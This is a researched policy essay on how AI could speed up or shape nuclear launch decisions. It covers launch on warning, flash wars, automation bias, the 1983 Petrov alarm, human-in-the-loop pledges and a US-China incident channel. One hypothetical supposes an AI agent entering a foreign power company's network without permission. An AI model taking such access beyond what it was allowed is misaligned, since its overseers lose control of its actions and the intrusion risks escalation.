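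In The Japan Times (2017), Blair gave the president at most ten minutes to decide, while the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis allows only two or three. Part of the gap may come from how much confirmation the president waits for. Ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is deliberating. A president who acts on the satellite data has seven minutes, but waiting until minute 15 for the radars cuts that to two.

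The president can also get less advice in that time than the procedure calls for. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference at which the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers would join the president, who alone can order a launch. But Blair reports that in exercises and real alerts the advisers often failed to join the call in time. In some cases none did, which left the president alone with the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces.

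This deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the launch. Both could wait longer if the president wanted more time.

### Why countries keep the option to launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an attack but before the attack lands. The idea is much older than modern AI. A declassified 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that launching on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine-launched missiles aimed at American silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later made launch on warning part of official nuclear policy.

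*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress requested, defends keeping the option to launch missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. If Russia were sure it could destroy American missiles in their silos, it might expect the United States to have a small force left and to give in. Russia can't count on that result if the missiles might launch first. A president with only minutes to respond is also harder to predict, which should make an attacker more cautious. The option also guards against an attack that kills the president or breaks the nuclear command system, since surviving weapons might then receive no orders.

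Keeping the option doesn't oblige a president to use it, and Chambers and colleagues note that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. An attack on a few silos would leave hundreds of other missiles, as well as submarines and bombers, so a president would have little reason to hurry. Only a massive attack that looked likely to succeed would create strong pressure, and Chambers and colleagues consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

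Blair argued in 2018 that practice differs from policy. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of American strategic forces, who said the operational system was built to push the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Officers call this "jamming" the president. Blair wrote that exercises still featured it, even after President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

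The record of false alarms partly supports both sides. In 1979 a test scenario entered the American warning system and looked like a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Chambers and colleagues point out that staff identified every such error before a president had to decide. Blair's earlier article warned that there were more missile launches to assess than ever, and that presidents had several times been notified of ambiguous threats, which had not happened even in the worst Cold War alarms. The good record under the old conditions therefore offers limited reassurance. A president with seven minutes to decide is also more likely to follow the rehearsed procedure than a policy document.

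Blair wanted to scrap silo-based missiles and rely on submarines, which can wait months for orders. That would remove most of the time pressure on the decision to launch. It would also leave an attacker with far fewer targets, so it makes sense only if the submarines are as hard to find as they now appear to be.

### Flash wars and the stock market

A flash war is a conflict that automated forces start or escalate before anyone can intervene, even though every machine works as its designers intended. Paul Scharre has done much to popularize the idea. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which he co-wrote, warns that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely.

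In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. The software in each swarm has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other detects the shots and fires back. The two governments could not have rehearsed this encounter, because neither would let the other practise against its real software.

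Altmann and Sauer point to a simpler case from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. To take invented numbers, suppose one program always charges 25 per cent more than its rival, and the other always charges 1 per cent less. Either rule could make sense for the seller using it. Together they raise the price by about 24 per cent a round (1.25 × 0.99 ≈ 1.24), so a $50 book passes $20 million after 61 rounds. That takes half a minute at two rounds a second, but two months at one round a day, by which time somebody will probably have noticed.

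Two armed forces can get into the same kind of spiral. If each answers the other's moves with slightly more force, the violence grows with every round. If one responds with enough restraint to outweigh the other's excess, the exchange dies down. Speed doesn't affect which of these happens, but it determines whether anyone has time to step in. A government also can't predict the outcome from its own rules alone, because the outcome also depends on the other side's rules, which it doesn't know.

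The usual model for a flash war is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices in New York collapsed within minutes, and high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell far faster than people can, played an essential part. Automatic rules called circuit breakers then suspended the fast trading and stopped the slide. The exchanges also cancelled many trades made at absurd prices.

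Countries at war have no such protection. Altmann and Sauer stress that governments, unlike stock traders, have no authority above them that can order both sides to stop. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship or the deaths of its crew either. Markets also tend to correct themselves, because investors buy shares that look too cheap, whereas a country that has just lost a ship has a new reason to fight.

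In other ways the comparison makes war look faster than it is. A computer can repeat a trade thousands of times a second, but drones have to fly to their targets, and they run out of fuel and ammunition. Two swarms could destroy each other in minutes, and the fighting between them would then stop until people sent more drones. Attacks on computer networks have fewer physical limits, so they resemble high-frequency trading more closely. If a cyberattack accidentally damaged a rival's missile-warning system, the rival might mistake the damage for the start of a nuclear attack.

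Altmann and Sauer accept that commanders have a reason to avoid this kind of automation and keep people involved, because machines could destroy their own side faster than anyone can stop them. They also limit their argument to rivals that both have such weapons. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider.

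Governments could try to build circuit breakers of their own. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart and bar them from attacking nuclear weapons, but they doubted that countries would accept the loss of military power. They preferred a complete ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Inspectors would struggle to verify either arrangement, because a country could change its software back minutes after they left. The proposed solution is a sealed recorder in each weapon, which investigators could examine after a suspected violation. The recorders might deter cheating, but they wouldn't stop a flash war that had already begun.

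Even without a treaty, a country could also program its swarms to retreat when the evidence of an attack is unclear. But a rival that learned of this rule could drive the swarms away with false signals. Altmann and Sauer establish that a flash war is possible, but their evidence comes from markets and from reasoning about software, so it can't show how likely one is.

### From fast battles to fast nuclear decisions

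A fast battle does not have to lead to a fast nuclear decision. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how it might:

1. AI lets conventional forces fight faster.
2. A government fears that it will lose the war, or its leaders, before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.
3. It adopts launch on warning, or gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons, which specialists call pre-delegation.
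4. A false alarm or a commander's mistake can then start a nuclear war.

This can happen even if no AI system controls a nuclear weapon or advises anyone about one. The cause is fear of a quick defeat, and that fear is reasonable because, as Horowitz puts it in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, machine speed can help a country win a conflict faster but can also make it lose faster. Governments have taken the third step before, without AI. Blair notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which the United States withdrew at the end of the Cold War.

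Each step can also fail. The war with Iran showed that forces can find and strike targets in minutes without deciding a war that quickly. Taking territory still requires moving troops and supplies. Horowitz adds that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and rushed decisions. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, so they are reluctant to give up control over nuclear use.

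The most important reply is that a country with a secure second-strike force can wait. Losing an air base doesn't force it into an immediate nuclear decision if its submarines will still be able to retaliate the next day. Among countries with less secure forces, Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as more tempted to automate, while Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* names North Korea and perhaps China.

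That reply covers retaliation for a nuclear attack but not the use of nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. Submarines that can survive for months are little help to a government whose army is about to collapse. If it wants to use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance, it has to do so before the collapse. Chambers and colleagues separate decisions that allow only minutes from those that allow hours or days, and they put a worsening conventional war in the slower group. Secure forces can remove most of the pressure to decide in minutes but not the pressure to act before a conventional defeat, and AI may shorten the time available from weeks to days by helping the enemy advance faster.

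Conventional fighting can also put leaders back under pressure to make nuclear decisions within minutes. Some countries use the same satellites, radars and communications for conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker that disables them to win a conventional battle may also blind the victim's nuclear warning system. A leader who was ready to wait may then worry that it will soon be impossible to send orders. A country can wait only if both its submarines and its command system can survive an attack.

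### Whether AI can give leaders more time

AI could also slow nuclear decisions down. If software recognised a missile launch sooner, the leader would have more time to think before the missile arrived. Horowitz connects this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. A few more minutes might allow some deliberate reasoning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, similarly said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* that AI could give leaders more "decision space" while a person kept the final decision.

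Blair's timeline suggests that AI could save time mainly by speeding up analysis. Satellites already detect a launch within about a minute, and better software can't help ground radars detect a missile before it rises above the horizon. Getting people onto a call takes another five minutes, which is harder to shorten. If AI cut the first assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. The extra two minutes would be useful, but the president would still have little time for a decision that could kill millions of people.

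AI might give leaders hours more warning by spotting preparations for a launch, such as unusual movements of missile crews. Chambers and colleagues recommend improving this kind of warning so that advisers can start work earlier. Such warning is also less certain, because crews make similar movements in exercises or as a precaution. If an enemy seems to be preparing an attack, a leader can use the extra hours to call the enemy's leader or to strike first.

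The president might not get the two minutes that AI saves on assessment. If planners keep the deadline for a decision at minute 17, the president has two more minutes to think. But they could also move the deadline to minute 15, so that the missiles leave their silos earlier and are more likely to escape. The president would again have seven minutes, and AI would only have made the launch faster. Planners who worry about losing the missiles have good reasons to prefer the earlier deadline. STRATCOM says in a speech on its website that it is developing AI-enabled tools to help leaders "respond to complex, time-sensitive scenarios". Such tools could be used either to give the president more time or to launch sooner.

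A country is more likely to keep the saved time if it doesn't need to fire early. It also matters whether the software is reliable and whether people can check its answers. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) said that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Presenters worried more about uncheckable results meant to support rapid decisions than about results that people could check without time pressure. Officers who distrust an accurate system will spend the saved minutes repeating its work, while those who trust a system too much (automation bias) may save time by skipping checks that would have caught a mistake.

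Procedures can also protect decision time. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, discuss a proposal called "default-to-delay", under which strange or inconsistent warning data would automatically slow the process down. They see this as a way to build in the caution of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983. However, an enemy could deliberately feed in strange data to delay a response to a real attack. A country that depended on quick launch would find that risk hard to accept, but one that could still retaliate the next day would lose little by waiting.

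Another proposal, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as "decide under attack", would let the president order retaliation during the attack but have the military wait until a set hour to carry it out. If the alarm proved false, the president could cancel the order. The president would still have to decide quickly whether to retaliate. The plan is useful only if the weapons survive until the set hour and communications can still carry a cancellation.

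A rival can cancel out the time a defender gains from AI by moving its missiles closer. If their flight time falls from 30 minutes to 15, the defender loses 15 minutes, far more than faster analysis could save. An agreement to keep missile submarines away from each other's coasts might therefore give leaders more time than any improvement in warning software, though each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying.

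## Whether a human decision still means anything when time is short

Giving a leader two more minutes only helps if the leader still makes the decision. Most governments that have made promises about AI and nuclear weapons have promised that a person will decide whether to use the weapons. They could keep that promise and still lose most of its value. For example, a president might read a summary that software wrote, choose among options it ranked, and approve a launch before a deadline it calculated.

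Specialists describe a person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and acts. With a human in the loop, the system doesn't fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. Some warships' guns can defend against missiles this way, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, as with a landmine, nobody can step in once the system is running.

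A weapon with a person in the loop fires only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop fires unless that person stops it. A supervisor on the loop who needs ten seconds to understand what is happening, but has only five, is therefore out of the loop in practice. An officer in the loop can't lose control in quite that way, because the weapon won't launch while the officer hesitates. But if hesitating might also mean losing the country's missiles, the officer will feel strong pressure to approve.

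### How authority passes without delegation

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war. A government can let machines respond by themselves, for instance to a cyberattack, or it can use software to make predictions and recommendations while people keep the final say. Erskine and Miller think leaders may give up responsibility even when they keep the final say, because people tend to follow computer outputs and may mistake fluent text for careful judgement. Some leaders may welcome this because it is easier to blame a machine for a war than to accept the blame themselves.

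Software can shape a launch decision even when a person must approve it and nobody has formally delegated any authority. For example, a warning centre might receive 10,000 sensor readings in an hour, of which its software passes 20 to the officers on duty. The officers can question those 20 but not the ones they never see. Other software then ranks possible responses by how many of the country's missiles each would save. Waiting for better information saves none, so it comes last or drops off the list. The software also calculates when the missiles must leave their silos and starts a countdown. That deadline assumes the president wants to save the silo missiles. A president willing to rely on submarines wouldn't have to meet it.

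In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of AI-generated options that leave out more creative solutions. He considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what the phrase means or how to hold anyone to it.

Human staff also filter information and push leaders towards particular options, as in the American practice of "jamming" the president. But a president can ask a general to explain a recommendation, and another general may disagree. Software may offer no explanation that anyone can check in time, and advisers who all rely on the same software may agree only because they share its errors.

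If officers approve 1,000 recommendations out of 1,000, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking, so a high approval rate does not show whether they are exercising judgement. A commander could find out by planting 50 known errors during exercises. The officers' review is worth something if they catch 45 of the errors, but it is mostly a formality if they catch five.

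### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow. Its computers processed data from Oko, a new network of satellites that watched American missile fields for rocket exhaust. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

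Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and a screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The computer rated the information as highly reliable. Four more launches then appeared. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, who would inform the General Staff and, through it, the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch anything. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, then waited several minutes to find out whether he was right.

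Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars had detected nothing, though they could only have seen missiles later in their flight. Oko was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. Still, he said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' view and looked like rocket exhaust. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

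*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate how much depended on him. His superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, and they too might have wondered why the Americans had sent only five missiles. But a report from the duty officer confirming an attack would have put everyone above him under pressure at a very tense time.

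Petrov was also lucky that his best argument was correct. A small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same on his screen. His judgement was valuable because he used knowledge that the warning system did not, such as how a war might start and how far to trust a new satellite, though that knowledge could also have misled him.

### How much an alarm proves

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any one occasion in peacetime is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million occasions, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

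In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100. Over 10,000 occasions there would again be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them, but this time there would be only about 10 false alarms. An alarm from the same sensor would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than at other times, which here is 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001). The table applies the rule to some variations, assuming that any second sensor is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

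| Evidence | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors give an alarm | 91% | 99.99% |
| One sensor gives an alarm, the other does not | 0.01% | 9% |
| One alarm, with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% | 99% |
| One alarm, with ten times as many false alarms | 0.1% | 50% |

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. If the radars detect nothing when they should be able to detect incoming missiles, the crisis probability falls from 91 to 9 per cent. But the radars can only provide that evidence once any missiles would be above the horizon, and by then an American president would have used up much of the available time. A second computer that processes the same satellite data is a poor substitute, because if sunlight on clouds causes a false alarm in one program, it may well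 cause one in the other.

The crisis column also depends heavily on the assumed prior chance of attack, which is a guess. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, one alarm means about a 50 per cent chance of attack. An intelligence officer or another AI system has to supply the prior, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks to check it against. The final figure will also be too high if the same evidence is counted twice, for example if analysts raise their estimate of the enemy's hostility because of unusual missile movements and the warning software treats those movements as separate evidence of an attack.

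### What AI would change in early warning

AI could reduce errors by learning to tell rocket exhaust from sunlight, fires and other sources of heat. It could also compare more kinds of data than a duty officer can. If it cut false alarms by 90%, a warning during a crisis would deserve more confidence. Tired and poorly trained people make mistakes too, so giving some of their work to software might prevent an accident.

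Nobody has data on real nuclear attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that developers would therefore have to train warning software on simulations. They can use real missile tests and space launches to teach it what a rocket looks like, but not what a nuclear attack looks like. The simulated attacks would reflect what engineers and intelligence agencies expect an enemy to do, so software trained on them may do poorly when the enemy does something else or when nature produces a pattern nobody thought to simulate.

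Warning systems are also hard to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, engineers would need to see it detect about 300 attacks without a miss. They can measure false alarms more easily because every day without an attack provides data, but most of that data comes from peacetime. A conventional war would involve many more missiles, explosions and damaged sensors, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher than the rate measured in peacetime.

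Hackers could also alter the training data or feed false signals to the sensors. A government planning a nuclear attack would want to hide it, while a third party that wanted the United States and Russia to fight would have more reason to fake an American attack on Russia. An attacker could also combine hiding and faking by causing repeated false alarms until the officers stop believing real ones. Better software might block some of these tricks, but the defender can't know which ones a rival has saved for a war.

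A warning system that almost never errs may weaken the human check on it. Petrov distrusted a system that was new, but an officer who has watched its successor work perfectly for twenty years has less reason for suspicion and less practice in handling a mistake. A government might also decide that such a system needs fewer officers, or none.

### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as a person's. In an influential 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with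 the aid also followed its bad advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate.

In later experiments by the same researchers, making participants accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced these errors, but having them work in pairs didn't. That is discouraging for nuclear procedures that rely on two people checking each other.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a military decision. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw brief images of possible targets and judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer about 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another.

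Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to ignore its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were more likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

None of these experiments tested nuclear warning officers, who might be more careful than students in a laboratory because their mistakes could kill people. Distrust can also be a problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a survey in which troops who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

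Trusting a machine too much has killed people, though. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz blames misplaced confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. His other example, the Air France crash of 2009, fits less well because the autopilot had switched itself off before the pilots lost control.

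These results show that automation bias is a realistic danger in a warning centre, but they can't show how often it would occur there. The experiments with students also suggest that adding a person is a weak safeguard unless that person has separate information and a reason to check.

### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. In the first, the automation bias period, people expect too much and use the technology for tasks it can't yet do well. In the second, the trust gap, they trust it less than they should because of earlier failures, even while it improves. In the third, calibration, their expectations come to match its real performance as they gain experience.

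The trust gap can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and kept soldiers on slower muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt the army's performance. A warning officer who distrusts good software might ignore its finding that an alarm is false. But Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning, because it would encourage officers to check.

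He considers the first stage the most dangerous. He argues that slow progress in AI may be fairly safe because armed forces won't think the systems are ready, while rapid progress may fix many faults before they cause accidents. In his view, the worst case is when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service before it is reliable enough to justify doing so.

It is less clear whether nuclear forces would reach calibration, so the cycle describes a danger more reliably than it predicts a safe outcome. Union soldiers could see whether a rifle worked, but warning officers may never see how their system performs in a real nuclear attack. They can learn from false alarms and exercises, but those reveal only part of its behaviour. Frequent software updates would make the problem worse, because the trust officers developed in one version may not suit the next.

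### Which countries might take the risk

Horowitz predicts that governments confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI because automation involves a trade-off. It can increase speed and let weapons operate for longer, but it may be unreliable. A government that can retaliate the next day has little reason to accept that trade-off, while one that fears losing its leaders or weapons in the first few minutes may find it attractive.

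Suppose two governments each think the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000. One believes that half of such attacks would prevent it from retaliating, so its yearly risk of being attacked and unable to retaliate is 1 in 2,000. The other has submarines that are hard to find and believes that only 1 per cent would, so its yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. An automated launch system would remove that risk but would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of firing by mistake. If both governments consider a mistaken launch as bad as being unable to retaliate, the first will think the system worthwhile and the second will think it reckless.

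Besides North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, Horowitz points to Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russia's interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers fits his argument. The US Air Force, by contrast, chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber. The general then in charge of American bombers explained in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

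He also expects autocracies to be more willing to take risks. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup, and software could reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapons. But an autocrat might also dislike giving power to a machine, and would have to trust the engineers who built it. Because these motives conflict, a state's type of government predicts its willingness to take risks less well than the vulnerability of its forces does.

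The second-strike argument is plausible but largely untested. American practice complicates it, because the United States keeps the option of launching silo missiles within minutes even though its missile submarines are among the world's most secure. A government's confidence in its forces can also be mistaken, as the Soviet Union's may have been when American forces were secretly tracking its submarines, and it can fade if a rival's sensors improve. The argument therefore depends on how secure governments believe their arsenals are, and those beliefs could change faster than the arsenals themselves.

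### Whether governments would ever hand over launch authority

Many people think no government would let a machine start a nuclear war. Governments have good reasons to be reluctant, because leaders want to control nuclear weapons, officers want weapons that work reliably, and a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it.

History gives little support for the claim that governments would never give up any control over nuclear launches. During the Cold War, the United States delegated launch authority to some commanders in advance, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch authority if the country's leaders were dead. The American system for sending launch orders needed a person to activate it, but it then delivered the order automatically to commanders in the field. In each case, a government gave up some control because it feared it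 might be unable to send an order later.

These arrangements did not let a computer decide freely between war and peace. The more believable danger is that a government might keep people in charge on ordinary days but prepare an automatic response for use if communications fail. It might then activate that response during a crisis and tell itself that the change is temporary. Leaders are least reluctant to delegate when they expect to lose control anyway, which is also when warning data is likely to be worst.

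### How nuclear command systems use AI now

No public evidence shows any country using modern AI to authorize a nuclear launch. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though they mentioned some work on protecting the nuclear command system from cyberattack. The Pentagon was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and had used it to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran.

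Kimball describes a more urgent situation, in which the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are "racing" to bring AI into conventional and nuclear command. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both showed signs of using AI more deeply in nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

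These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since nuclear uses of AI can be a low priority and still be growing. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop had already reported the use of AI in some early-warning and signal-processing work. Outsiders can't know how much officers depend on it because of secrecy. A tool that an agency classifies as conventional intelligence may also shape a nuclear decision, for example by indicating that an enemy is about to attack.

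### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, which committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers the information behind a launch order as well as the order itself. But the review did not say how much time the human must have, or whether glancing at a machine's conclusion would count as being in the loop.

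In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had now made a public commitment, but a narrower one than that in the American review. A country could honour it while letting AI detect attacks, select targets and recommend a response.

Under the defence authorization act for the 2025 fiscal year, which became law in December 2024, it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This protects the carrying out of a decision more clearly than the steps leading up to it. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

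The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went further and called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The operative paragraph, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), therefore covers the systems as well as the final decision. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

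Every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. An earlier committee vote had gone 115 to 8, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a separate resolution on military AI in general passed the committee by 166 votes to 5.

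The nuclear resolution's wider scope may help explain why governments that accept human control of launch decisions still refused to vote for it. They can promise that a human will make the final decision while keeping their warning and command systems secret, but oversight of those systems would raise questions about how they work. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the vote mainly shows what the nuclear powers are unwilling to endorse.

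Russia's position is especially important because Russia has so many weapons on high alert. It opposed both UN resolutions. Horowitz gives France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as examples of countries that have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. India took a clearer position in October 2026, when its representative said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

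Presidents Trump and Xi appeared to widen the American-Chinese commitment when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, was vaguer, reporting only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

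Even under Bessent's version, the two governments could disagree about what counts as major. Both might consider it minor if one drone shot down another, but a series of such incidents could start a war. Broader negotiations have made little progress. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that month with a pledge to hold further discussions over two years and no binding rules, after the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

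### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that may prevent misunderstandings, rather than arms control.

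Before the November meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted that the governments still had to decide what counts as an incident and who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a way to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

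Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for very different arrangements. He would also ban AI systems from attacking nuclear command networks by themselves. Sisson would let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those networks. These proposals would reduce the number of frightening incidents and help governments discuss any that occur, but neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

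A communication channel between governments would be most useful in a crisis that unfolds more slowly than a missile attack. Suppose an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network without anyone's permission. American officials could explain what had happened, share technical records and shut the agent down over several hours. If Chinese sensors appeared to show missiles arriving in ten minutes, there might be no time for these steps. The explanation would also be hard to believe, because a government carrying out a deliberate attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Sharing records that the other side can check and stopping the activity immediately would be more convincing than an apology.

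The channel also has to keep working during a crisis, when the countries need it. Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication group in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

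## Whether automated threats deter

If a government promises that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, its enemies have a reason to doubt its nuclear threats, because that person may decide not to launch. The government could try to remove this doubt with an automated threat, which a machine would carry out without any further human decision.

### Why anyone would believe a ruinous threat

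Under MAD, a country that carries out a nuclear threat can expect its own destruction in return. The threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is still fairly easy to believe, because a country that has already lost its cities has little more to fear. Threats over smaller stakes are much harder to believe. French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris, and a threat to start a nuclear war to keep a conquered province is even less believable.

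*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that political scientists disagree about whether such threats work. Sceptics cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Evidence for the other view is that American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. President Vladimir Putin would have made that decision himself, so a rival can take a nuclear threat seriously without any automation.

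Thomas Schelling suggested that one way to make a ruinous threat believable is to give up the ability to back out. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

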